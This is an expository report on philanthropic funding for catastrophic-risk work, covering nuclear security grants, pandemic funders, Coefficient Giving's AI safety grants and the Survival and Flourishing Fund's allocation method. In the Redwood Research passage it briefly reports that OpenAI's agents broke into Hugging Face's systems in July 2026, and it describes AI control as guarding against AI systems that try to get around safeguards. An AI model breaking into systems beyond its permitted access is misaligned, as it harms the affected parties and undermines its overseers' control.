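In *Statement by Ted Turner on the Announcement of the Nuclear Threat Initiative*, Turner (2001) called for the complete elimination of weapons of mass destruction, but gave Nunn the "more limited objective" of practical steps to reduce the threat. He thought people who disagreed about abolition could still agree on those steps. Critics of the Cold War foundations would recognise NTI as a moderate programme with allies in government, though here an abolitionist donor chose that approach deliberately.

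### Small grants and large government programmes

NTI could never afford to secure the world's bomb material itself, so it looked for small payments that would get governments to spend more. In 2002 it gave $1.15 million to a new nuclear security fund at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. The United States matched the gift immediately, and NTI's *Annual Report 2004* credits the gift with helping to attract over $35 million from more than a dozen countries. At Shchuch'ye in Russia, NTI put $1 million towards a railway to carry chemical weapons to a destruction plant. The plant cost about $1 billion, most of which came from the American government.

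NTI also says it prompted a US government programme that has spent more than $3 billion removing or eliminating over 200 bombs' worth of uranium and plutonium. This is much weaker evidence than a list of the grants, because it shows only what the government spent after NTI acted. Some of that spending would probably have happened anyway, since the September 2001 attacks had made nuclear terrorism an urgent concern in Washington.

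The removal of uranium from a poorly secured reactor in Belgrade in 2002 is a better example of what private money could add. Yugoslavia wanted help cleaning up the reactor's spent fuel in return, but American officials had no authority to pay for that. NTI promised $5 million for the clean-up, and the uranium went to Russia.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) both receives and makes grants, so its money is easy to count twice. NTI's *Annual Report 2006* lists $959,930 for Harvard's Managing the Atom project to track progress on nuclear security around the world, and up to $1 million for *Last Best Chance*, a film about nuclear terrorism that NTI produced with Carnegie and MacArthur.

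### Buffett's fuel bank

Most nuclear power stations run on low-enriched uranium. A country that fears losing its foreign supply may build its own enrichment plant, but the same technology can produce material for bombs. Governments had discussed a shared fuel reserve for decades without creating one.

Buffett became an adviser to NTI in 2002, when he pledged it $2.5 million, and he encouraged Nunn to bring him "a big idea". Nunn proposed an international fuel bank. Opening it with enough uranium to refuel a large reactor three times would cost about $150 million. According to NTI's *The IAEA LEU Bank* (2017), Nunn suggested that governments match Buffett's money dollar for dollar, but Buffett insisted on two dollars for each of his. He also wanted the offer to expire after two years, to give governments a reason to act and to avoid tying up his money indefinitely.

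Nunn announced the offer in September 2006. Governments had pledged the required $100 million by March 2009, after Buffett had begun extending the deadline, eventually by three years in total. The second condition was approval by the IAEA's board, where some countries suspected a plan to take away their right to enrich uranium. The IAEA assured them that they could use the bank without giving up that right. The board approved the bank in December 2010 by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions.

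Kazakhstan offered to host the bank in 2011, but the two sides took four years to agree on the terms. The bank opened in August 2017, almost 11 years after Buffett's offer, and received its uranium in 2019. Nearly all the promised money arrived. NTI's *IAEA LEU Bank Donors* lists $49.54 million from the United States, $10 million each from Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, $5 million from Norway, and €22.8 million of the €24.4 million the European Union had offered.

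Buffett's terms probably made his match more effective than the Singularity Institute's fundraisers, whose patrons might have given the same amount anyway. His money would go to the fuel bank only if governments contributed. Extending the deadline made his threat to withdraw the money less believable, but he did so only after NTI's staff had shown him progress.

The grant clearly achieved its immediate aim of creating an institution that governments had failed to create by themselves, but there is much less evidence that it achieved its larger aim of limiting the spread of enrichment. The Emirates, the newcomer to nuclear power that helped pay for the bank, had already ruled out enrichment as a matter of policy, and Iran went on enriching uranium after the bank opened. The bank might still influence an undecided country, even if no country ever uses it.

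### NTI without its two patrons

Turner died in May 2026 and Buffett later the same year. NTI's *2025 Impact Report* (2026) lists neither as a donor. Individuals supplied 47 per cent of NTI's revenue in 2025, foundations 31 per cent, companies 19 per cent and foreign governments 3 per cent. NTI therefore depended less on foundations than the nuclear groups that lost MacArthur's support.

Even so, NTI has been drawing on its savings, spending more than it received in donations every year from 2020 to 2024. Donations averaged about $15 million a year in that period, down from about $37 million a year from 2017 to 2019, according to ProPublica's *Nuclear Threat Initiative Inc*, a summary of NTI's tax filings. NTI's $76.4 million in net assets at the end of 2024 would have covered nearly three years of spending, though donors may have restricted some of that money to particular projects.

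NTI spent $23.2 million in 2025. Its largest programme, formerly a nuclear one, was biological risks, at $4.8 million, compared with $3.6 million for nuclear policy and $3.2 million for securing nuclear materials. The biology programme covers the misuse of AI to design pathogens and "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. NTI had also persuaded the US government to conduct a review, from 2022 to 2024, of its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised nuclear launches, and was promoting similar reviews in China, India and Pakistan.

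### The Skoll Global Threats Fund

Jeff Skoll made his fortune as eBay's first employee and later its president. In April 2009 he gave $100 million for a new fund run by Larry Brilliant, a doctor who had led Google's philanthropic arm, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Former eBay Chief Skoll Starts Fund Aimed at ‘Urgent Threats’* (2009). The fund took on climate change, pandemics, water security, nuclear proliferation and conflict in the Middle East.

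The fund's staff first looked for solutions common to all five threats, much as Szombatfalvy did, but later decided to tackle each separately. The fund hired experts on the threats instead of experienced grantmakers. Besides making grants, it brought other donors together and led some projects itself. It closed the Middle East programme after a few years because the programme was unlikely to have a measurable effect soon.

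The Skoll Global Threats Fund shut down at the end of 2017, having spent its $100 million, and published an 18-page account of what it had learned. Giving Evidence's *What the Skoll Global Threats Fund learnt with its $100 million* (2017), a review by a consultancy that studies philanthropy, praises the fund for admitting mistakes but complains that the account describes a few successful grants without explaining how the fund picked them or what proportion of its grants failed. The review also argues that demanding measurable near-term progress on global threats was an impossible task. Its author was a friend of the man who had run the Middle East programme, and acknowledges that this probably affected the review. But the criticism about near-term progress is hard to dismiss, because MacArthur ran into the same difficulty with its nuclear "big bet".

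Skoll continued some of the fund's work, so the reviewer was too quick to take the lack of further money from him as a sign that it had made little progress. While the fund was still operating, he announced $50 million for a pandemic programme, according to KFF's *Global Health Experts Call For Greater Focus On Implementation Science*. When the fund closed, its climate and pandemic teams became independent organisations and the Skoll Foundation took over its peace and security work, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Inside a Coordinated Response to COVID From a Billionaire* (2021).

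The pandemic team became Ending Pandemics, which developed tools for detecting outbreaks. The Skoll Foundation later committed $5 million to continue that work at the University of Arizona through a training academy and an endowed chair, according to the university's *$5M Skoll Foundation gift will help protect communities from future pandemics*. Some of the fund's work therefore continued after it closed, though on a smaller scale than the original $100 million programme.

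Only part of the $100 million would count as catastrophic-risk funding under a narrow definition. A representative of the fund told the Marina Times that some of it went to climate campaigning, including Al Gore's Climate Reality Project. Water shortages and the Middle East conflict could cause terrible suffering without threatening humanity as a whole.

### Universities, vaccines, asteroids and polycrisis

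Two older philanthropies helped make Cambridge's work on extreme risks less dependent on technology donors. The Leverhulme Trust, established by the will of the soap manufacturer William Lever, awarded £10 million in 2015 for a Centre for the Future of Intelligence. CSER helped to establish the centre, which studies AI's present effects and long-run dangers. The Templeton World Charity Foundation, whose money came from the investor John Templeton, supported a CSER project on managing extreme technological risks. Leverhulme's grant was worth more than Musk's $10 million gift at the exchange rate of the time, but it funded one centre over ten years rather than dozens of research teams.

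Much larger sums went to pandemic preparedness. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which pays for vaccines that companies have little commercial reason to develop, started in January 2017 with money from governments and two foundations. The Gates Foundation and Wellcome, a British medical research charity, each promised $100 million over five years. Their combined $40 million a year was almost as much as all private donors were giving to nuclear security.

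CEPI also has one of the clearest results of any funder in the field. Since 2018, it had been supporting an Oxford vaccine against MERS, another coronavirus disease. When COVID-19 appeared, the Oxford team used the same technology for the vaccine that AstraZeneca manufactured. CEPI also gave early support to Moderna's vaccine. Governments and companies supplied most of the money for both, so the foundations can claim only part of the credit, but they had started paying before the danger was obvious.

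Private donors fell far short of replacing government funding when the B612 Foundation tried to pay for a space telescope. Former astronauts and scientists founded B612 in 2002, and in 2012 it announced plans for Sentinel, a telescope that would find dangerous asteroids and cost about $450 million. Donors gave only a small fraction of that. NASA ended its agreement to help in 2015, and B612 turned to software that finds asteroids in images from existing telescopes. NASA went on to develop its own space telescope for finding asteroids.

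A newer group of funders supports research on "polycrisis", a set of crises in different systems that make one another worse, as when a war raises food prices and the higher prices bring down governments elsewhere. This idea is close to the central idea of *Governing Boring Apocalypses*. The V. Kann Rasmussen Foundation, whose money came from selling roof windows, funded environmental work before it moved into polycrisis research. The Cascade Institute in British Columbia, which opened in 2020, is one of the main research groups. So far the field has produced mostly concepts, models and networks of researchers, and it is too young to judge by results.

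### Living people and future generations

Many effective altruists who fund this work are longtermists, who give great weight to how present actions affect people who may live thousands or millions of years from now. On this view, a disaster that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99 per cent of people, because it would also prevent all future lives. Funders outside effective altruism more often start with a particular danger and the people it threatens today. The Nuclear Threat Initiative has asked donors to imagine the day after an attack and what they would wish they had done to prevent it.

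The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate, because Turner and Skoll both took extinction seriously without needing a theory about the distant future. Turner told NTI that an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia would be "the end of humanity", and in 2001 he spoke of leaving a safer world to his grandchildren. Skoll thought that none of his other philanthropy would matter much if the world failed to deal with these threats.

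Longtermists and these other funders differ most over dangers of intermediate size. A terrorist bomb made from stolen uranium could kill hundreds of thousands of people, and preventing one was among NTI's first priorities. A single explosion would be unlikely to end civilisation, so a longtermist might spend the same money on preventing a war between nuclear powers. CEPI's donors can justify a vaccine by the lives it saves in an ordinary epidemic, but a longtermist would want to know whether it would help against the worst engineered pathogens.

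Because NTI and CEPI started with established threats, they could persuade existing government departments for nuclear security and public health to share the cost. But a new danger may have no such department and no donor who already cares about it. NTI spent $851,168 on its AI programme in 2025, about 4 per cent of its budget, though its biology programme also works on AI.

### Would counting them make the field less concentrated?

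These funders should be included mainly because removing bomb material or speeding up a vaccine reduces the same risks whatever the donor's motives. Leaving them out would also make Open Philanthropy look like almost the only private funder of biosecurity, even though Gates and Wellcome had put large sums into CEPI. Readers would also miss some useful expertise and several places where a researcher with a good project might apply for funding.

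Some of these funders' influence doesn't appear in grant totals. In 2024 NTI and CEPI created an agreement under which funders of biology promise to assess the risks of the research they support. The next year NTI brought Wellcome, the Gates Foundation and others together to coordinate their safety practices. If a large science funder refuses to pay for a dangerous experiment, that may reduce the risk of a pandemic more than a small biosecurity grant would.

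The argument against counting these funders is that their money supports only certain kinds of work. CEPI will not pay for a philosopher to study human extinction, and B612's donors did not support research on controlling advanced AI. Adding CEPI to the list would make funding look less concentrated on average, but it would not help an AI safety institute that had lost its main donor.

The case for counting Skoll and Buffett is also weaker because researchers cannot apply to either for money now. Skoll's fund no longer exists, and Buffett's $50 million was a single gift whose effects took more than a decade to appear. NTI's donors in 2025 included Coefficient Giving and Giving What We Can, an effective altruist group whose members pledge part of their income to charity, so counting NTI's whole budget as independent money would exaggerate the diversity of the field's funding.

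Counting these funders makes more difference for some risks than for others. Private funding for pandemic preparedness looks much less concentrated once it includes Gates and Wellcome, and nuclear funding looks somewhat less concentrated once it includes NTI's individual and corporate donors. For AI, only Leverhulme among these funders made a grant that was large for its time, and that grant went to a single centre.

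## Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and its global catastrophic risk grants

Since the late 2010s, the field's largest source of money has been the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, a married couple. They give through their foundation, Good Ventures, mainly on the advice of Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving was on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, a hundred times what Musk gave in 2015.

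### From GiveWell to Coefficient Giving

Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and then Asana, which makes software for managing work. He also invested early in the AI company Anthropic. After reading Peter Singer's book *The Life You Can Save*, he and Tuna became the youngest couple to sign the Giving Pledge, a public promise by billionaires to give away most of their wealth. Tuna left her reporting job at the *Wall Street Journal* to work on philanthropy full time, and the couple started Good Ventures in 2011.

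Good Ventures formed a partnership with GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Karnofsky had co-founded. GiveWell looked for charities with strong evidence behind them, mostly in global health, and the partners set up GiveWell Labs to look for opportunities in other fields. They renamed it the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, and it became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Good Ventures still pays for many of the grants GiveWell recommends and for up to 20 per cent of GiveWell's running costs.

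Karnofsky had declined to recommend the Singularity Institute in 2012, but he took its subject seriously. In 2016 he put the chance of "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, at at least 10 per cent within 20 years. Alexander Berger, now the chief executive, calls this early view prescient in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025). He originally worked on the health side and doubted that AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought.

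Open Philanthropy stayed separate from Good Ventures because it hoped to advise other donors too. The couple behind Good Ventures plan to give away the vast majority of their wealth within their lifetimes, so Open Philanthropy spent its first decade preparing to give at the rate they wanted. Once that work was on track, it turned its programmes into funds that other large donors could join. It chose the name Coefficient Giving because a coefficient multiplies whatever it is paired with (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

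### How it chooses causes

Coefficient Giving thinks a donor's most important decision is which causes to support, and it chooses causes by three criteria. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how badly. Neglectedness is how little philanthropic money the problem already attracts, which matters because the first donors can take the best opportunities. Tractability is how much progress more money could buy.

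Existential risk was neglected when Open Philanthropy studied the field in 2014. The two largest institutes working on such risks in general, FHI and MIRI, each had an annual budget of about $1.1 million. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that philanthropists still gave about 20 times as much to limit climate change in 2023 as to AI safety in 2024. Tractability was harder to judge. Berger remembers the first AI grants as highly speculative, because few people could do the work and nobody had a clear strategy.

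Each large grant makes a cause a little less neglected, so Open Philanthropy weakened one of its reasons for funding AI safety as it built up the field. It has kept expanding this funding because it thinks advances in AI have made the danger more urgent and the research more useful, now that researchers can test their ideas on capable models.

### Hits-based giving

Coefficient Giving will fund work that is likely to fail if success would do enough good. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* compares two grants of $1 million. One would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90 per cent chance of achieving nothing and a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000 deaths. The expected value of each grant is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability:

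- safe grant: 1 × 500 = 500 deaths prevented
- risky grant: (0.9 × 0) + (0.1 × 5,000) = 500 deaths prevented

A donor who cares only about expected value would be indifferent between the two grants, because both cost $2,000 per death prevented. When Open Philanthropy introduced the approach in 2016, it was open to projects that were more than 90 per cent likely to fail. It borrowed the idea partly from venture capital, where a few enormous successes pay for many losses.

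Grantmakers have to guess the probabilities. If the risky grant's real chance of success is 5 per cent, it prevents only 250 deaths on average, half as many as the safe grant. Coefficient Giving suspects that its estimates are too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, and treats this as a practical reason to favour safer grants. A funder also needs to make many risky grants to have a good chance that at least one succeeds. If it makes ten independent grants, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, there is a 35 per cent chance that all of them fail. It takes 22 grants to bring that chance below 10 per cent.

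The method is much less reliable for existential risks. Suppose a $10 million grant has a 10 per cent chance of lowering the probability of human extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, it prevents 0.1 × 0.000001 × 8 billion = 800 deaths on average, at $12,500 each, so both grants in the first example are better. If success would lower the probability by one in 100,000, the cost falls to $1,250 per death prevented and this grant is the best of the three. Nobody has data to show which figure is closer to the truth, and counting future generations would make the grant look far better.

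Coefficient Giving accepts that formal estimates for individual grants are less useful when the goal is to prevent a catastrophe. In these areas its staff set intermediate goals and use their judgement to rank proposals.

There is also less evidence that hits-based giving works for catastrophic risks. The successes that Coefficient Giving describes in detail are in protein design, housing and farm animal welfare. Its list of disappointments includes post-COVID-19 advocacy for pandemic preparedness, which had early momentum but failed to secure most of the proposed government funding.

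Its best example from AI safety is probably MATS, a mentoring programme for new researchers. Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 in 2019 to the student side project that grew into MATS, and the first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people and reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Some of them would have entered the field anyway, and MATS has needed much more money since 2019, so its present size can't be credited to the first grant alone. But adding even a few good researchers to the field would justify a $250,000 grant.

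### Dividing the money

Coefficient Giving practises "worldview diversification", which means dividing money between several sets of moral and practical assumptions. It does this because one cause might receive the whole budget if it ranked all causes on one scale. A longtermist could conclude that nothing compares with preventing extinction, while someone who cares about animals even a little might put everything into ending factory farming. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* lists four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and a view that includes animals.

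Coefficient Giving's main argument for dividing its grants among worldviews is philosophical. People who hold these worldviews disagree about what counts as good, and more evidence cannot settle that. Its practical argument is that returns diminish, so once a funder has paid for the best work in one area, the best remaining work in another may do more. Coefficient Giving openly accepts that this approach does not do the most good possible by any one standard. A donor confident that extinction matters most would do better, on that donor's own terms, to give everything to preventing it.

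Coefficient Giving has no precise formula for dividing its money between worldviews, and it said in 2016 that the shares need not be equal. The largest budget in existential-risk research therefore depends on the judgement of a few leaders and, ultimately, of Moskovitz and Tuna. Berger expected the organisation to have $2 billion to give away in 2026. At that level, moving five percentage points from one worldview to another would shift $100 million a year.

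Coefficient Giving tries to equalise marginal returns within a worldview, and sometimes between worldviews, so that the last dollar does about as much good in every fund. If the last $1 million spent on AI safety does 12 units of good and the last $1 million spent on biosecurity does 8, moving $1 million from biosecurity to AI safety gains about 4 units. As more money moves, the AI team funds weaker proposals and the biosecurity team drops its weakest ones, until the two marginal returns are equal. The rule needs a common unit, such as a reduction in the chance of catastrophe, so it works better within a worldview than across several.

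In March 2026 Berger wrote that the organisation should worry less about such trade-offs as its budget grows. He said many of its best grants had far exceeded its minimum standard, but only because staff had first found a founder or helped create an organisation. A grantmaker who compares only existing proposals would miss those opportunities. He also warned that funders who take this more active approach can start to believe they have all the answers and treat grantees as subcontractors.

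### A grant from first call to payment

Before 2026, Open Philanthropy rarely asked for formal proposals. For an American nonprofit, the process usually began with a one-hour call to discuss the idea with an investigator, who, if interested, wrote a short note for senior staff. If they agreed, the investigator spent one to three months examining the plan, its potential benefits and risks, and how the nonprofit would use grants of different sizes. This took about 20 hours of the applicant's time, according to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, although an earlier version estimated two to ten.

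A longer write-up then went to the investigator's manager and senior leadership, who generally decided within one or two weeks. After that, an outside funding partner carried out legal checks and paid the grant. This last stage took a median of 22 days in 2024 for American nonprofits other than universities, and 76 days for universities outside the United States. A typical grant took about two to four months from the start of the investigation to payment. Complex grants could take much longer, because the investigation alone often lasted four to six months.

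After the money arrived, the investigator usually checked in every six months, often by phone. Most grantees did not have to write formal reports. Grantees that wanted a renewal went through another investigation.

In spring 2026 Coefficient Giving shortened its investigations and removed some of the steps. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, proposed an institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Under the new process, Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million 12 days after its first conversation with him. A typical investigation and decision would previously have taken at least five weeks.

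Tsimerman is not a typical applicant, and the old system could also move fast. Experienced staff already had small budgets for discretionary grants, and one grant went from proposal to approval in three days. The new rules let staff make large grants quickly too, but fewer people have a chance to spot a mistake. Coefficient Giving thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years, in which case a good project that starts six months late could lose much of its value. If AI develops more slowly, delays from the extra checks would have done less harm.

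### The grants to the Future of Humanity Institute

Open Philanthropy's early grants to FHI were large for the field but tiny by its present standards. It funded the institute's biosecurity work in 2016 and gave general support in 2017. In July 2018 it recommended awards of up to £13,428,434 over three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute*. It had committed $12,250,810 of this by early 2021, and the rest depended on FHI hiring the right people.

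The committed amount averages about $4.1 million a year, nearly four times FHI's entire 2014 budget. The largest parts paid for a training programme under the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, biosecurity research and a group studying AI governance. Open Philanthropy added $3,121,861 for early-career researchers in 2021. It also gave $400,000 through a separate charity, Effective Ventures Foundation UK, for administration.

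These grants let FHI grow far beyond its first few researchers, but they could not protect it from its conflict with Oxford. Part of the 2018 award was conditional on hiring, an early sign that hiring was a constraint as well as money.

### The slow start in technical safety

In the two years to March 2024, Open Philanthropy nearly doubled its annual giving to more than $750 million and more than doubled its staff to about 110, according to *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger 2024). It also decided to expand its work on global catastrophic risks. But it spent only about $50 million on technical AI safety research in 2024, a pace that Berger admitted a year later had been "too slow".

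He gave two main reasons. The organisation had trouble hiring qualified senior people, and after disappointing results from its earlier technical grants, it was slow to notice that better AI models were making such research more worthwhile. Ajeya Cotra, who had managed these grants, moved to other work in 2024. The organisation looked for a senior outsider to replace her but didn't find one, and Peter Favaloro took over late that year. Berger thought it had also been slow to hire someone to work on AI information security, which includes preventing the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

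These internal problems affected researchers because few other funders could replace a budget of that size. Coefficient Giving later said it was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, an independent pool of donors' money, had backed some technical work in the meantime.

In early 2025 Favaloro's team published a detailed call for proposals, planning to spend at least $40 million. Technical safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 (a later count, slightly lower than the earlier one) to $157 million in 2025. The team made more than 200 grants that year, averaging less than $800,000 each. Berger's admission was only about the pace of spending. The larger budget could still prove to be a mistake if the additional research is poor, and he acknowledged in 2025 that it was too early to know.

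### From $168 million to over $1 billion

Coefficient Giving's AI portfolio includes technical research, security and field-building. The table compares its commitments to that portfolio with its commitments to biosecurity. Coefficient Giving published the 2026 figures in September, so the AI figure is a forecast for the whole year, while the biosecurity figure is the total so far.

| Year | AI safety ($ million) | Biosecurity ($ million) | AI dollars per biosecurity dollar |
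|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 168 | 30 | 5.6 |
| 2025 | 351 | 65 | 5.4 |
| 2026 | over 1,000 | over 150 | about 4.4 to 5, if biosecurity grants continue at the same rate |

AI received about 85 per cent of the combined AI and biosecurity funding in 2024 and 84 per cent in 2025, and would receive 82 or 83 per cent in 2026. Dividing the two published figures for 2026 directly gives a ratio of 6.7, which wrongly suggests that the balance has moved towards AI. Coefficient Giving explains its new urgency mainly by progress in AI, but its biosecurity budget has grown at least as fast as its AI budget. The two causes overlap, since one of the main worries about advanced AI is that it could help someone design a pathogen.

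The increase in AI grants surprised Berger, the chief executive. In March 2026 he warned that they might not rise dramatically that year, because staff might spend their time setting up new organisations that could absorb more money in 2027 and 2028. But in August alone Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to the AI portfolio, slightly more than in all of 2025.

One reason for the change is that transformative AI is now forecast to arrive sooner. Coefficient Giving also expects many new donors, particularly people with shares in AI companies, and wants organisations to be big enough to use the donors' money well. An institute needs time to find managers, hire researchers and make plans, so $10 million now may do more for its growth than $10 million in two years. If the new donors do not appear, Coefficient Giving will have encouraged its grantees to take on costs that it may have to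 keep paying itself.

### The largest grants

Most of Coefficient Giving's catastrophic-risk grants over $20 million date from 2026. The largest in AI safety is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. It works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. The grant is slightly larger than Coefficient Giving's whole technical safety budget for 2025. Because Resolution has no record as an organisation, Coefficient Giving is relying on Irving's, in keeping with its belief that people's past performance is one of the best predictors of success.

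Redwood Research is to receive more than $70 million over two years. It had already received $36.6 million in November 2025, according to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). Redwood helped develop AI control, methods meant to keep an AI system safe even if it tries to get around its safeguards. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI brought in outside investigators. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, and two researchers from METR, which tests AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The investigation is an example of what the money can buy, since OpenAI could call on experts whose salaries it did not pay.

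Coefficient Giving is granting $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which collects public data on AI progress. That is more than double what it gave Epoch in the previous four years, so its average annual support is now at least 2.7 times as large. Epoch plans to roughly triple its capacity and start new work on the economics of AI.

The three grants total about $298 million, nearly 30 per cent of the $1 billion expected for AI safety in 2026. Coefficient Giving has encouraged its strongest grantees to ask for more, including larger budgets for computing and higher salaries to compete with AI companies. Large grants also save staff time, which Coefficient Giving says is the main limit on its work. Investigating one grant of $68 million takes far less time than finding 85 good projects at $800,000 each. Small, unfamiliar projects may lose out because nobody has time to look at them.

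### Money from other donors

Other donors provided more than $200 million of the over $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed in 2025, up from over $100 million, or about 15 per cent of the total, in 2024. The organisation appears to be growing less dependent on one couple, but mostly in causes other than global catastrophic risks. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside donors had given over $300 million in two years, mainly for global health. Two large pooled funds address lead poisoning and economic growth.

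The public cannot easily check how much of the outside money went to catastrophic risks, because Coefficient Giving's grants database generally omits it. The organisation advises more than 20 people who give significant amounts to AI safety, and usually suggests they make their own grants instead of pooling their money. It claims it can typically find them opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spends on AI safety.

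Part of the claim rests on grantees wanting only a minority of their income to come from any one source. If a group will take no more from Good Ventures than it raises elsewhere, $1 from a new donor allows it to accept another $1 from Good Ventures. That would account for a factor of two, provided the extra Good Ventures dollar does as much good as the new donor's. Any multiple above two depends on how Coefficient Giving rates the opportunities it has found but Good Ventures declines to fund. The estimate appeared in an appeal to new donors, which is a reason for some caution, but funders rarely say that other donors' money would do more good than their own.

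### Four billion or eight?

In November 2025 Coefficient Giving (2025) put its giving since 2014 at more than $4 billion. Its website later listed over $5 billion. In September 2026 TNW reported about $7 billion, and by November Coefficient Giving claimed over $8 billion and more than 6,000 grants. Starting the count in 2012, as one of its brochures does, makes little difference because the early grants were small.

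Growth explains much of the increase. Coefficient Giving planned over $1 billion for AI safety and $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, and had already committed more than $150 million to biosecurity. Even without grants for animals, science or other causes, these add up to at least $2.15 billion. That exceeds the $2 billion Berger gave as the year's total in September, so his figure may have been rough, or he may have counted payments instead of commitments. Since "more than $4 billion" could mean almost $5 billion, adding the 2026 commitments brings the total to somewhere between $6.2 billion and a little over $7 billion. Grants for other causes and outside donors' money could account for the rest.

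The $8 billion probably also includes money that had not yet reached any charity. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, reported that by the end of November Coefficient Giving had funded only about $373 million of grants from the $1 billion promised for 2026. The $8 billion evidently excludes the further $3.5 billion announced that day, since including it would have brought the total well above $9 billion.

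Coefficient Giving has not published a reconciliation, so this is only the most likely explanation. For money given by late 2025, $4 billion to $5 billion is the safer range. Both lifetime totals include spending on malaria nets, housing campaigns and farm animals, so neither shows how much the couple has spent on existential risk. Even in 2026, the planned commitment to GiveWell's health charities was about as large as the one to AI safety. Some of the AI money may eventually go to health as well. Coefficient Giving also invests in AI and biosecurity, and it has promised future equity from those investments to a charity that distributes malaria nets, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026).

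## The Survival and Flourishing Fund and its allocation algorithm

Jaan Tallinn, an early funder of four existential-risk institutes, has given much of his money since 2019 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Unlike Coefficient Giving, which employs permanent staff to choose grants, SFF recruits a panel of part-time evaluators for each round and uses a computer program to combine their preferences. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb and a few others have sometimes joined Tallinn as funders. Tallinn was the only funder of the main 2025 round, in which SFF recommended $34.33 million in grants.

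### Tallinn's pledge and the fund's growth

In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* (2020), Tallinn committed to giving a minimum amount each year from 2020 to 2024, set at 20,000 times the year's lowest price of the cryptocurrency ether. In 2021 the minimum was $14.4 million, and he gave $22 million (*Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview*, 2022). By 2024 the minimum had risen to $42 million, and he made $51 million in grants and spent another $2 million on administration and software (*Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, 2025). The pledge then ended, but he kept giving and promised at least $10 million for SFF's 2025 round.

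The table adds up the rounds listed in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and its later announcement for 2025.

| Year | Rounds | Estimate in advance ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1 | 1–2 | 2.0 |
| 2020 | 2 | 3.3–4.5 | 5.4 |
| 2021 | 2 | 17–22 | 19.4 |
| 2022 | 2 | 13–18 | 18.1 |
| 2023 | 2 | 19–31 | 42.3 |
| 2024 | 2 | 6–19 | 24.0 |
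| 2025 | 1 | 10–20 | 34.9 |

The 2023 total includes $9.6 million from Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme, which Tallinn asked SFF to include. Without it, the total is $32.7 million. The table excludes grants made outside the rounds, such as those by the Initiative Committee, which SFF set up in 2024 to make grants without waiting for applications. The 2024 rounds account for less than half of what Tallinn gave that year, although some of the money awarded in them may have been paid later.

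The total has exceeded SFF's highest estimate every year since 2023, and in 2025 it did so by almost $15 million. Tallinn evidently gives more when the evaluators find more that he wants to fund, which makes SFF's budget hard to predict.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund estimated total funding of $20–40 million for 2026, with half for its main track and the rest for smaller tracks and new rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. It expected to announce the main results in September and the others by the end of November, but none appear to be public as of early December.

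### How the S-Process works

SFF uses a method called the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". Each evaluator draws a curve for each applicant, showing how much good the next dollar would do as the applicant's funding grows. In 2021 the software built this curve from three numbers: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be worthless, and how sharply the curve bends in between. Evaluators could also put a value on saving money for a later round.

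The evaluators then investigate applicants, discuss their biggest disagreements and revise their curves. Meanwhile, Tallinn draws similar curves showing how much he values letting each evaluator direct another dollar, and these determine how much money each evaluator gets to allocate. The program simulates the evaluators taking turns giving a small sum, $1,000 in 2021, to the applicant where they value the next dollar most. Each grant lowers the value of further money to that applicant on everyone's curves. Tallinn can adjust the results before he decides what to pay.

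Suppose a funder has $70,000, two evaluators called Ana and Ben, and three applicants. The funder values the first dollar directed by Ana at 10 and the first directed by Ben at 9. To keep the arithmetic simple, every value in this example falls by 0.1 with each $1,000. Ana therefore directs the first $10,000, which brings the value of her next dollar down to 9, the same as Ben's. The two evaluators then split the remaining $60,000 equally, so Ana directs $40,000 in total and Ben directs $30,000.

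| Applicant | Ana's value for the first dollar | Ben's value for the first dollar | Grant under the S-Process | Grant if the curves are averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid survey | 10 | 0 | $35,000 | $20,000 |
| Vaccine laboratory | 0 | 10 | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| Policy group | 7 | 7 | $5,000 | $30,000 |

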